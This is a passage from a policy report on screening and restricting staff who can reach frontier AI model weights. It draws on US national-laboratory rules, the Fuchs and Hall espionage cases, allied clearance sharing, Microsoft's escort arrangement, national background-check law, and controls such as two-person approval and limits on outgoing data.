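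Each scientist has a host, who must understand the scientist's work well enough to know what she is doing and must report suspicious activity. Under the order, laboratories are to keep the number of visitors per host reasonable. Scientists from countries of risk cannot host one another. A scientist from any country on the department's sensitive list needs a waiver to directly supervise a contractor employee with a clearance. A similar rule at an AI developer would affect many foreign-born team leaders.

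Approval lasts at most two years for people from sensitive countries and for sensitive subjects, and four years otherwise. The scientist must report a change of employment within 30 days. If the laboratory learns something new that bears on the risk, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or end her access.

The system has some large exemptions. Scientists who use certain shared research facilities under a standard user agreement do not need the risk-matrix review, and some can begin before their indices check is complete. This keeps expensive equipment open to many researchers, but the strictest checks do not apply to everyone who comes in.

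### The ban on four nationalities and the argument over the rest

In December 2024, Congress was preparing to bar citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). The ban began on 15 April 2025 at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The Department of Energy's 2026 order also applies the ban to nuclear weapons factories and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion.

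According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the Secretary of Energy can waive the ban case by case, but must tell Congress at least 30 days before the person enters and state that the visit is in the national interest. The summary also lists an exemption for permanent residents, although the order describes the ban as covering "any citizen or agent" of the four countries. If the exemption applies as summarised, a Chinese scientist with a green card could still enter Los Alamos, subject to the department's other checks.

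The other 14 laboratories can still admit people from all four countries. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted about 40,000 foreign citizens with access to the national laboratories in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

More recent figures come from a June 2026 letter by Republican senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton, published in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). Citing department data for fiscal year 2025, the senators counted about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 people in formal employment. Chinese nationals also used the shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely, though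 one scientist may account for many of those uses.

Lee and Cotton argue that the department cannot safely admit people whom China's National Intelligence Law obliges to help Chinese spies. In an earlier letter, the Office of Senator Tom Cotton (2026) asked for a ban on all Chinese nationals at every laboratory to protect the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to build an AI and supercomputing platform for science. According to MeriTalk, the office wrote that Chinese nationals would "turn everything they know over" to the Chinese Communist Party. MeriTalk also reported that Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science at the department, told a Senate hearing that the ban should extend beyond the weapons laboratories.

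Some in Congress want to go further. The House of Representatives' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), or GATE Act, would cover all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the four countries. The Free Beacon reported in August 2026 that the bill would also revoke existing approvals, though the secretary could grant waivers where the benefits outweighed the risks. Lee's office had said in June that Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it.

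The senators' figures show that many Chinese nationals work at the laboratories, but not how many have stolen anything. In their letter, the senators ask whether these scientists can reach controlled technology, which suggests that they did not know. Their argument covers both a visitor who spends an afternoon at a conference and an employee who spends two years on a supercomputer, although the employee has far more opportunity to steal. The claim that every Chinese national will hand over everything goes much further than the law the senators cite. That law gives Beijing a way to pressure scientists in America, but it is not evidence of how often Beijing does so or how many comply.

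The department argues for openness on the grounds that much of its unclassified research depends on international collaboration. Even supporters of tighter limits accept part of this argument. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported that a Senate Intelligence Committee bill to restrict access called scientific cooperation "critical" to keeping America's technological lead. The bill would have exempted permanent residents. Laboratory directors can approve many requests when the department delegates that authority to them, and they remain accountable for those decisions. They therefore have to consider both what research would be lost if they refused a request and how they would be blamed if someone they approved stole information.

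### Which system suits model weights

An AI developer could hardly operate under the terms of an LAA. Most leading AI researchers working in the United States came from other countries, so a permission meant for rare cases would have to cover much of a typical research team. The developer would also need to show that no suitable American was available for each post, but this would not establish that the foreign candidate can be trusted.

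The release test is also a poor fit for model weights. A developer would have to ask whether it could accept an employee's government having a copy of its best model. For a frontier model, the answer is probably no for almost any country, including close allies, so the test would probably exclude nearly all foreign staff from the raw weights.

The laboratories' system is the better starting point for most AI staff. Its officials consider what a person will work on as well as where she comes from, and they set an end date that forces another review. An engineer who tests an unreleased model could have a host who understands the tests and notices when she asks for things she does not need. A developer could adopt these features without copying the ban on four nationalities.

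The laboratories have two advantages over a private developer. They can search the files of American intelligence agencies, while a developer has to rely on commercial records and the applicant's own answers unless the government agrees to help. Much of the laboratories' unclassified research will also be published eventually, so a leak may lose them only a head start, whereas a developer cannot undo the loss of its weights.

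For raw weights, a developer should therefore add the controls that come with a Limited Access Authorization. It could give each person access for a stated task, end that access when the task is done, and never leave anyone alone with a copy. The government requires the supervisor to be a US citizen, but a developer does not need to if a second person watches everyone who handles the weights, including Americans.

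## Accepting an ally's clearance, from Klaus Fuchs to today

When a Norwegian sonar specialist applies for a Limited Access Authorization, she submits her Norwegian clearance certificate, and American officials investigate her anyway. During the Second World War, however, the Americans accepted Britain's clearances for the scientists it sent to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. Governments still accept each other's clearances, but on stricter terms, and an AI developer with a London office might hope to use this arrangement.

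### What the British knew

Fuchs was a German physicist and a member of the German Communist Party who fled to Britain in 1933. After war broke out, the British interned him as an enemy citizen, first on the Isle of Man and then in Canada, according to MI5's account, *Klaus Fuchs*. They later released him, and in 1941 Rudolf Peierls recruited him to Tube Alloys, Britain's secret atomic bomb project. Peierls was a German-Jewish refugee who had become a British citizen the year before.

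Officials hesitated at first. Peierls recalled "some difficulty about security clearance" and being told not to tell Fuchs what the work was about (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*). This would have been a form of restricted access, but a theorist can hardly do useful calculations without knowing what they are for. In *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*, a history based on MI5's files, Kassimeris and Price (2023) write that Fuchs got his clearance despite MI5's concerns, after Peierls vouched for him.

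*How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003) reported that newly released files showed MI5 had repeatedly failed to investigate Fuchs properly, although it had information from Germany that he had been a Communist Party member. Officers had some reason to doubt information from Nazi Germany about a refugee, and they did not have all the evidence. But other German exiles in Britain knew about his politics, and a determined investigator could have asked them.

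Lenient adjudication probably did more harm than the missing evidence. Kassimeris and Price note that a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs received clearances during the war. Officials would have refused them in peacetime, but the war effort needed physicists. Peierls was also a poor choice of referee because he was short of theorists and wanted to hire Fuchs, though no one has shown that he was dishonest.

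Fuchs hadn't started spying when he applied, so no investigator could have caught him doing it. He offered his services to the Soviets in late 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, through Jurgen Kuczynski, an exiled German communist. Linwei Ding's thefts at Google also began after Google hired him. Unlike Ding, Fuchs already had a motive that an investigator could have found. He later said he believed the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb, an unsurprising view for a communist whose country of refuge was fighting on their side.

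### What the Americans accepted

Fuchs became a British citizen in 1942 and went to the United States with the British team the following year. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes rigorous FBI background checks on everyone in the Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. But the project accepted Britain's clearance of Fuchs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later said he had asked for and received an assurance that Britain had vetted its scientists. He thought that insisting on controlling their vetting himself would have insulted an ally.

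An assurance of this kind gives the receiving country a conclusion without the reasoning. An American officer could not tell from the clearance alone that MI5 had doubts about Fuchs, or that the British had set them aside because they were short of physicists. He might have weighed the same facts differently. Britain's need for a theorist in Birmingham in 1941 was a poor reason to let Fuchs see the design of the finished bomb at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists built it.

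Fuchs worked on many of the designs and equations for the first bombs and described them to Harry Gold, an American citizen who carried the information to Soviet intelligence. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* says he loaded secret papers, including a scale drawing of the plutonium bomb, into his car and drove them out of Los Alamos. When he had no copies, he wrote down equations and data from memory. A young English physicist shared an office with him for two years and suspected nothing. Historians estimate that Fuchs saved the Soviet Union one to two years of work.

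### How investigators found him

In 1946 Fuchs returned to Britain and joined Harwell, the government's atomic research centre, where he became head of theoretical physics, according to the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy*. MI5 reviewed his record, including old allegations that he was a communist, and found nothing incriminating. Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, remained uneasy about him. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947 but saw nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for communist connections but kept Fuchs.

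Arnold distrusted foreign-born scientists in general because of "that hidden part of their life spent in the country of their origin", an early version of the problem of missing records. But Fuchs is a poor example of that problem, because MI5 already had the most important fact about his life in Germany on file.

A secret Anglo-American codebreaking project called VENONA eventually exposed Fuchs. The Soviets had been careless with their ciphers, which allowed the project to decode reports of his meetings with Gold. By 1949 investigators had two suspects, Fuchs and Peierls. MI5 opened Fuchs's letters and tapped his telephone from July, again without result. Prosecutors could not use the decoded messages in court without revealing VENONA. William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, spent months winning Fuchs's confidence until he confessed in January 1950. A judge sentenced him to 14 years, the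 maximum. Williams notes in *The Fuchs Case* that the governments long kept the method of discovery from the public.

A private developer has no equivalent of VENONA. If a foreign service recruits one of its engineers and handles him competently, the first real evidence may reach a government agency, which may not want to tell the company how it knows.

### Whether a nationality rule would have stopped him

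After the arrest, Senator John Bricker said that he had always opposed using foreign scientists on atomic projects and that Fuchs made him more certain he was right. Whether a ban would have kept Fuchs out depends on its terms. A British ban on non-citizens would have excluded him in 1941 but not after he was naturalised the next year. An American ban on all foreigners would have excluded him along with the rest of the British team, while one that exempted British citizens would have let him in.

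A rule based on birthplace would have excluded Klaus Fuchs, but also Peierls, whose work with another refugee, Otto Frisch, helped convince Britain that a bomb was possible. If the rule had also covered Americans, it would have excluded the German-born Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and the Italian-born Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor. Without these scientists, the bomb would at least have taken longer to build.

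A bar on non-citizens would not have excluded Theodore Hall. Hall was born in New York and was an 18-year-old Harvard physicist when the Manhattan Project recruited him to Los Alamos. Within a year he had offered the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb, on his own initiative and, like Fuchs, out of conviction. Soviet messages decoded by the VENONA project led investigators to him too, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. He admitted nothing, and without a confession to use in place of the decoded messages, prosecutors never charged him.

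An investigator could have checked every year of Hall's life in his home country, but Hall had only just become an adult. A young citizen and a recent immigrant can pose much the same problem for an employer, since neither has a long record to examine, but employers tend to notice it only with the immigrant.

Bricker could fairly answer that Hall gave away less than Fuchs did, and that stopping one of two spies has some value. But Fuchs's politics were a much better warning than his German birth, which he shared with Peierls and Bethe, and even screening for politics would have flagged many people who never spied. In 1941 officials had a specific concern about Fuchs and a possible remedy, limiting what he knew, but they gave it up when it became inconvenient.

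The suspicion that followed Fuchs's arrest hurt other scientists. On the day the arrest became public, MI5 applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several atomic researchers, and Peierls was among those it watched. His wife Genia wrote to Fuchs in custody that officials and friends would now suspect his colleagues too, "because if you could, why not they". Kassimeris and Price found that new security measures kept some scientists from continuing work that required classified access.

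The case also caused a crisis between London and Washington. Clement Attlee's government, wanting to show the Americans that it took security seriously, introduced positive vetting for atomic work. Officials had mostly searched existing files for anything against a person, much like the indices check at America's national laboratories. Under positive vetting, they made active enquiries about the person's life. The Americans' trust therefore depended on how Britain vetted people as well as on the result.

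### How one government vouches for its people now

Allies now sign bilateral security agreements in which each government promises to protect the other's classified information to a comparable standard and to give it only to people who have a clearance and need the information for their work.

Suppose a British submarine engineer has to visit a shipyard in Connecticut. Her employer's security staff send a visit request through British government channels. British officials then give their American counterparts a security assurance, which confirms her identity, nationality and clearance level. The American officials decide whether to approve the visit and which information she may see. She does not get an American clearance, and nobody in the United States repeats her background investigation. The Norwegian specialist faces more scrutiny because she wants to work for an American contractor,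 while the British engineer still works for a British one.

The Americans learn her clearance level but do not ordinarily receive the file behind it. If a British adjudicator worried about her brother's business in Moscow but decided it was harmless, the Americans may never hear of it. An assurance also gives her no right to any particular document, and it does not settle whether she can be trusted with something outside the classified system.

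Governments normally give these assurances about their own nationals, which leaves out many of the people an AI developer most wants help screening, such as an Indian engineer who has lived in London for six years. Naturalised citizens are included, as they were in 1943, so the receiving country still depends on how well its ally investigated their earlier lives. Arms-export law, by contrast, lets a foreign company rely on a host government's clearance for an employee of a third nationality.

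### The British levels and their American counterparts

The lowest British check is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which the State Department accepted as screening under its arms-export rule. The employer carries it out, and the government's *National security vetting* guidance emphasises that it is not a formal clearance. *United Kingdom Security Vetting* lists five levels above it. Three are the Counter Terrorist Check, the Security Check and Developed Vetting. The other two, the Accreditation Check (used mainly in aviation) and Level 1B, matter little here.

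| British check | What it is for | Rough American counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard | Ordinary access to government assets | The basic check on federal staff | The employer does it, so quality can vary |
| Counter Terrorist Check | Work close to public figures, or unescorted access to sites at risk of terrorist attack | None | It concerns places and people more than secrets |
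| Security Check | Long-term, frequent and uncontrolled access to SECRET material | Secret | It can also allow occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET material |
| Developed Vetting | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material | Top Secret | Some American agencies add a polygraph, and both countries control the most sensitive intelligence separately |

British departments commonly expect about three years' residence in the country for a Counter Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Officials can make exceptions when they can check a person's time abroad. Like the American test for gaps in a record, these residence expectations can leave a recent immigrant's earlier life unexamined.

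The largest difference is that the United States clears only its own citizens, while Britain can also clear foreigners, although many British posts are open only to British nationals. A Polish engineer with a British Security Check has passed roughly the same investigation as an American with a Secret clearance, but he could not hold the American clearance. If the two governments treated the levels as interchangeable, the United States would be accepting people whom its own rules exclude.

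Individuals cannot apply for a British clearance themselves. The government department responsible for a post decides which level it requires, and the person must be working for the government or one of its industry partners. An engineer at an AI company's London office who handles only commercial weights has no department responsible for her post, which is the same obstacle her employer faces in California.

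### What the AUKUS partners are considering

Even close allies find it hard to move cleared people between countries. Britain, the United States and Australia formed AUKUS in 2021 to build nuclear-powered submarines and share advanced military technology. In April 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) listed security clearances among the barriers that keep workers from moving between the three. The committee asked the British government to produce a plan within six months for "mutual recognition or continuity" of clearances for AUKUS work, and to consider a special visa.

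Under mutual recognition, Australia would accept a British engineer's clearance when she arrives in Adelaide. Continuity would mean that she still has her British clearance when she comes home. Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy, told the committee that experts can lose their clearance while supporting a partner country and have to reapply, which leaves them unable to do useful work on their return. Continuity looks easier to arrange, because Britain could presumably change its own rules without anyone having to trust a foreign investigation.

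Ministers were cautious about mutual recognition. When asked about it on 8 June 2026, Dan Jarvis, the defence secretary, restated Britain's commitment to AUKUS and promised the Defence Committee a full response, as Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026) records. The committee published that response on 9 July in its *1st Special Report* (2026).

In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness called mutual recognition of clearances one of the simple, practical foundations of closer defence work, but said that many of the decisions would ultimately rest with the United States. Washington has moved faster on equipment than on clearances. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY26 NDAA Executive Summary*, on the annual defence bill, describes exempting re-exports and retransfers between the allies from licensing requirements. A government can inspect a shipment and specify its use, but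 when it trusts an engineer cleared by an ally, it relies on an investigation it did not see.

Employers have a more immediate reason to want change because they need workers. Baird Maritime's *An AUKUS visa could ease submarine skills shortages*, an opinion piece by partners in a company that helps businesses move staff abroad, puts Australia's shortage of skilled trades workers at 110,000. It proposes a visa that would come with mutual recognition of clearances. The partners would profit from more movement of workers, but the committee heard similar complaints from industry.

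None of this would help most AI staff, because the proposal covers only AUKUS work. It might help an engineer who builds military AI under the partnership, but not a colleague who maintains the weights of a commercial model. It would also leave out Canada and New Zealand, the other two members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

### What an agreement for AI staff would need

A government could bring AI developers into the existing clearance system by classifying their model weights. Agencies could then sponsor clearances for the developers' staff, and allies could exchange assurances about the people they have cleared. But a developer would have to treat its main commercial product as a state secret. In the United States, its foreign engineers would also need Limited Access Authorizations, which officials reserve for rare cases, so classification would exclude many of the people it was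 supposed to help screen.

The British Counter Terrorist Check suggests another approach. An older page of *United Kingdom Security Vetting* says it applies to unescorted access to certain military and "industrial or commercial establishments" at particular risk of attack. Britain therefore already vets some people because of where they work, whether or not they see classified papers. It could define a similar check for anyone who can copy a frontier model's weights. The content would have to change, since an investigator looking for links to terrorism may not ask about a job offer from a foreign ministry.

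Britain and the United States would then need an agreement that explicitly covers unclassified weights and lets a developer, or a department acting for one, request the check. It should also cover residents of any nationality, because an agreement limited to British and American citizens would not help the Indian engineer in London. AI Frontiers warns that the government might be unable to complete background checks on a large share of the researchers a secret American AI project would want. An agreement could let officials report that they had checked only the engineer's six years in Britain.

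Fuchs's case is a strong argument for sharing more than a pass or a fail. The investigating government could tell its partner which concerns it considered, what it could not check, and what conditions it relied on. If officials had told Groves in 1943 about Fuchs's communist past and MI5's unease, Groves could have refused him or restricted what he saw. Intelligence agencies will resist this, since even a short summary may point to a source, and an engineer may reasonably object to a foreign government learning about her family. A brief statement of the type of concern, sent with the engineer's consent, would protect both her and the source better than handing over the file. The investigating government would also need to tell its partner promptly if it later changed its mind.

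Developers should also consider the host government's interests. The British wanted their scientists at Los Alamos, which gave them a reason to describe those scientists favorably, and a government that hopes to attract AI companies may judge applicants just as generously. Vetting a London team would also give the British government a list of the people there who can access an American company's weights. Close allies spy on each other less than enemies do, but the list would be useful to any intelligence service that wanted the weights, and to anyone who stole the list from that service.

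## Background checks at overseas offices

No agreement between governments covers people who work with commercial model weights, so a developer has to screen staff abroad using whatever records each country lets an employer collect. Where those records are limited, the developer can restrict what the staff can do. Microsoft relied on such restrictions for nearly a decade while engineers in China helped maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Americans with security clearances, whom Microsoft called "digital escorts", were supposed to keep the work safe.

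### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. This was a problem for Microsoft when it wanted to run the department's cloud systems, because many of its engineers worked in India, China and the European Union. The investigative newsroom ProPublica, which exposed the escort system in July 2025, reported that officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to do the maintenance. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, said this would have cost too much and called escorts "the path of least resistance".

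An engineer in China filed a request to take on a maintenance job. An escort in the United States took the request and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. The engineer never controlled the system directly, so Microsoft could say that only Americans handled the data. The systems held unclassified material that directly supported military operations.

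Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with Microsoft's staff in China. One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

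Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, explained that an engineer could send a malicious script called "fix_servers.sh" and the escort wouldn't know. He thought the damage would be limited, and pointed out that every session was witnessed and recorded. Under federal guidelines for maintenance in government offices, escorts were already supposed to be technically qualified as well as cleared. Microsoft insisted on the clearance, which was evidence of the escort's honesty, but the risk came from the engineer.

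Microsoft said it had other safeguards, including automated code reviews and an internal process called Lockbox for approving requests. These may have caught things the escorts missed, but the company would not explain how Lockbox worked. Nobody has shown publicly that an engineer abused the system.

The government approved the arrangement, apparently without understanding it. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The plan stated that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel", but it did not mention that these personnel included foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be contractors. An official could have taken the phrase to mean Americans whose background checks were still under way. Microsoft also chose and paid the outside firm that assessed its compliance, as the government's process allows.

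### What the Pentagon changed

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within days of the July report. In August the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent the company a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, ProPublica reported. He had written that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain the department's systems, but the department said that escorted foreigners might be an acceptable risk, depending on their country.

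The department's new rules, issued in September, allow foreign staff from "non-adversarial countries" and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they oversee. According to ProPublica, companies must also log the identities of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, and every command and changed setting. Investigators can use these logs to reconstruct a session afterwards, but only a competent escort can stop a harmful session before it does damage.

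Congress went further in December. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* describes a ban on direct or indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The word "indirect" matters because Microsoft's engineers had worked through another person who entered their commands. The law also required Hegseth to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026 and annually for three years after that. ProPublica reported that, as of July 2026, the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything.

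Accounts differ on whether the ban depends on where someone works or where they come from. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes it as applying to people located in certain countries. It would then cover a Danish engineer in Shanghai but not a Chinese engineer in Dublin. This makes some sense, because police in Shanghai can question the Dane or take his laptop regardless of his nationality. They cannot directly reach the engineer in Dublin, though they may be able to reach her parents.

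### What an employer can check in Britain

In Britain, a private employer can check a fair amount about an applicant's recent life there. The usual criminal check is a basic certificate from the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a government agency. Anyone aged 16 or over can request one for £21.50, and an employer can apply with the person's consent. The certificate lists only conditional cautions and "unspent" convictions, those whose rehabilitation period has not ended. More detailed certificates can include older convictions and police intelligence, but they are only for certain roles, such as work with children. An engineer who handles commercial weights would not ordinarily qualify.

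The Disclosure and Barring Service's *Guide to Basic DBS checks* gives an average of 2.6 million basic checks a year, of which about 36,000, or roughly 1.4 percent, reveal a conviction. A clean certificate therefore does little to distinguish one applicant from another, even among applicants who have lived in Britain all their lives.

A British criminal record check is even less informative for someone who has just arrived in the country. *Checks for Staff and Volunteers from Overseas*, by the safeguarding charity Thirtyone:eight, warns that the Police National Computer holds only a limited number of overseas convictions. A newcomer may receive a clear certificate because Britain has no record of her. The charity recommends getting a police certificate from every country where the person has lived. NHS Employers, which advises the health service, suggests considering an overseas check for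 anyone who has spent six months or more abroad in the past five years. It also notes that some countries do not share such records for employment purposes.

For other records, NPSA's *Employment Screening* (2023) is the fullest guide. NPSA, the National Protective Security Authority, is the part of MI5 that advises organisations on security. It proposes three levels of check:

- At the minimum level, an employer confirms identity, residence and the right to work, and asks the applicant to declare any criminal record.
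- The medium level adds a basic DBS certificate, qualifications, a search of media coverage, and a reference from the most recent employer covering at least three years.
- At the high level, the employer also confirms past jobs and the reasons for leaving them, and looks into the applicant's finances.

Employers should verify identity first, because every later check depends on searching for the right person. UK Government (2024) rules for the state's own staff likewise require identity and right-to-work checks before anyone applies for a clearance. A passport is good evidence of identity, but NPSA warns that people can use false birth certificates to obtain genuine passports.

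Many British companies follow BS 7858, a private-sector screening standard. It covers at least three years of an applicant's history and allows no unverified gap longer than 31 days. An employer can finish the checks up to 12 weeks after someone starts work, or 16 weeks if they cover more than five years. NPSA prefers employers to finish before the first day, which is surely right for anyone who could copy model weights in an afternoon. Financial checks typically show insolvencies and six years of court judgments over debts, but not income from a second job.

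### Switzerland, India and Japan

Swiss employers can collect information about an applicant only if it bears on her suitability for the job or is necessary to carry out the contract. This limit, in Article 328b of the Code of Obligations, allows more questions for an engineer with access to model weights than for a receptionist. An applicant can order an extract from the national criminal register and show it to the employer. Convictions no longer appear on the extract after a period that depends on the sentence. Employers also commonly ask for an extract from the debt-collection register, which goes back five years. Each debt-collection office keeps its own register, so someone who left debts in Geneva may have a clean extract from Zurich.

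Education and employment are easier to confirm. Swiss universities can verify degrees, and every employee has a right to a written reference that describes her work and conduct. The reference has to be truthful but also well-meaning, so former employers often express criticism as faint praise, which a security team in California may miss.

India has no single criminal-record certificate that a private employer can order. Police forces in some states verify employees at their home addresses, and passport offices issue police clearance certificates for people going abroad. Screening companies also search online court records, where common names and different spellings make it easy to match the wrong person or miss a record. How far back these searches go depends on the state and the court.

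Indian employers can confirm identity with a passport or tax card. They have generally been unable to insist on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number, since a 2018 Supreme Court judgment. They can verify degrees with universities or through a national digital store of academic records. Most salaried technology workers also have a provident fund account, which holds retirement savings and records contributions from each employer. If an applicant shares this record, overlapping contributions may reveal an undisclosed second job, but the record omits informal work and foreign employers. Applicants can also supply a credit report, which usually covers several years of borrowing.

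India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is unusually helpful to AI developers that screen staff. It lets employers process personal data without consent for certain employment purposes, and it gives preventing corporate espionage as an example. But the records an employer needs may not exist, and an employer in Bengaluru still has to find a police station that will respond to its request.

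Japan is the hardest of the four countries for criminal checks. The police issue criminal-record certificates mainly when a foreign authority requires one, such as for a visa, and ordinary domestic employers cannot get them. An employer can ask about convictions, but needs the applicant's consent to collect the answer and usually has no official record to check it against.

Official guidance also discourages Japanese employers from asking about birthplace, family background and beliefs, because companies have used such questions to discriminate. An American export lawyer would want to ask about some of these topics. An AI developer hiring in Tokyo could more safely ask every applicant for a job with access to model weights about paid work for other companies or governments, and explain why it needs the information for that job.

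Japanese universities can confirm degrees. Former employers must give departing employees a certificate if they request one. It can cover dates of employment, duties, position, pay and reason for leaving, but includes only the items the employee asks for. A pension record can help fill in the dates. Lenders' credit data is for judging whether a borrower can repay, so employers checking finances have little to use beyond bankruptcy notices in the official gazette.

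The Japanese government can find out much more than an employer can. Under a clearance system that began in 2025, it investigates the criminal records, finances and foreign ties of company staff who need certain protected economic-security information. As in Britain and the United States, an engineer would not qualify for clearance just by working on commercial weights.

### European data law and the problem of consent

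In the European Union, where several developers have offices, an American developer often cannot solve these problems by having each applicant sign a consent form. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows the processing of data about criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The employer also needs one of the general legal grounds for handling personal data, such as a legitimate interest in protecting its weights.

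An employer has to look for a national law that permits the particular check, and these laws differ. In Ireland, police vetting is mainly for work with children and vulnerable adults, and an employer commits an offence by making an applicant request their own police file and hand it over. A developer with offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich may be able to lawfully require the same certificate in only some of them.

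Consent is also a weak legal basis for background checks. Under the GDPR, a person must give it freely and be able to withdraw it. European regulators consider that employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, because they fear the consequences. If an engineer will lose her job unless she signs, her signature is little evidence that she consented freely. If she later withdraws consent, a developer that relied on it alone must stop using the data. The employer's documented need for the check, limited to what the role requires, is usually a better basis.

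Britain kept the text of Article 10 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data Protection Act accepts genuine consent as one possible basis for handling criminal records. Switzerland has its own law. In all these places, sending a file to headquarters in California requires further legal safeguards, so it can be simpler for a local team to run the check and report only the result.

These laws permit careful screening but require an employer to explain why it wants each record. That is a useful discipline, but it can also leave a developer with a serious security concern and no lawful way to check the register that would resolve it.

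### One applicant, three countries

Suppose a 30-year-old engineer applies to a developer's London office for a job with access to raw weights. She grew up in Pune, earned a degree in India and worked in Bengaluru until she was 24. She then spent four years at a company in Tokyo and has lived in London for two.

The developer first checks that the names and dates on her Indian passport and British immigration record match her degree certificate. It then contacts the university and each employer, using contact details it has found itself. She requests police certificates from India and Japan. The resulting file might look like this.

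| Period | What the employer can probably confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| India, to age 24 | Her degree, her job in Bengaluru, and a police certificate based on her home address | Trouble with police elsewhere in India, and cases under another spelling of her name |
| Tokyo, 24 to 28 | Her dates and position, and perhaps a manager's opinion | Any convictions, if the police refuse a certificate for a private job, and most of her finances |
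| London, 28 to 30 | Her current job, unspent convictions and court judgments over debts | Side work that she has not disclosed, and private contacts |

A company that applied only the three-year minimum in BS 7858 would check her two years in London and one in Tokyo, but not her time in India. Under the NHS guideline, it would consider a police check in Japan but not in India, because she left India more than five years ago. Both rules are reasonable for ordinary jobs, but they make her file look more complete than it is, because it doesn't show gaps in the years that weren't checked.

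If she agrees, the developer can narrow the gap in Japan by interviewing her former manager and a colleague she did not nominate. ProtectUK, the British police's counter-terrorism advice service, recommends exploring unexplained gaps during recruitment. Interviewing her at length about her years in Tokyo might also reveal inconsistencies, but these can be honest mistakes about dates, and someone with a prepared false account may avoid them.

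Even certificates from every police force would not show that a foreign ministry had recently offered her a job, and the same would be true for someone who had never left Kent. As in the earlier calculation for non-citizens, the importance of her missing Japanese record depends on how many thieves checks catch when records are complete. Controls on her access can reduce the risks from both the missing record and a recent job offer.

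### What restrictions can make up for

The simplest control is to keep weights out of the overseas office. If no machine in a Tokyo office stores them, for example, burglars or police cannot take them from a disk there. But an engineer in Tokyo with an administrator's password can still copy the weights from a data centre in Iowa, so the developer also has to remove the engineer's permission to do that.

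Most staff need to use a model only through an interface that makes its weights hard to copy, so the developer needs to know much less about these staff. They could still collect enough of an unreleased model's answers to help train an imitation.

"View-only" access, which the Pentagon described as a safeguard for escorted foreign engineers, would be a poor substitute for background checks. It stops someone from changing a system, which was the main worry in the Microsoft case, but anyone whose computer can read the whole weights file can copy it. A safe form of viewing would have to show engineers only results or small samples and keep the full file off their computers.

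Limits on outgoing data make model weights slower to steal. If a model's weights occupy two terabytes and the only connection out of the secure system carries ten gigabytes a day, copying them takes 200 days, which gives the developer a long time to notice. The limit does little to protect small, valuable files, such as a page describing a new training method. It also fails if a single administrator can raise it.

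A developer can require two people to approve any export of weights or change to the controls. An employee who has been bribed or threatened then has to deceive or recruit a colleague. This compensates for a missing police record better than most further checks would, because it works no matter when the first person became dishonest. But the second approval adds little protection if the person giving it doesn't check the request. It may also add less than it seems to if both people live in the same country and the same police have power over them.

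Logs do not stop someone from taking a copy, and they help little until someone reads them, as with Linwei Ding's transfers at Google. The reader also has to recognise a harmful command. If a developer has nobody qualified and free to review its logs, they will provide little more than evidence for a later trial.

The Microsoft case shows most clearly why supervisors need technical skill. A competent supervisor of the engineer in London would understand her task, read a script before it ran, and ask why a routine repair needed access to a weights file. The developer could also have other engineers review common scripts in advance, so that nobody had to judge unfamiliar code during a call. Skilled supervision is expensive because someone able to check every command could often have done the work herself, and Microsoft adopted escorts to avoid paying for enough such people. An AI developer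 can keep the cost down by supervising only the few tasks that touch raw weights.

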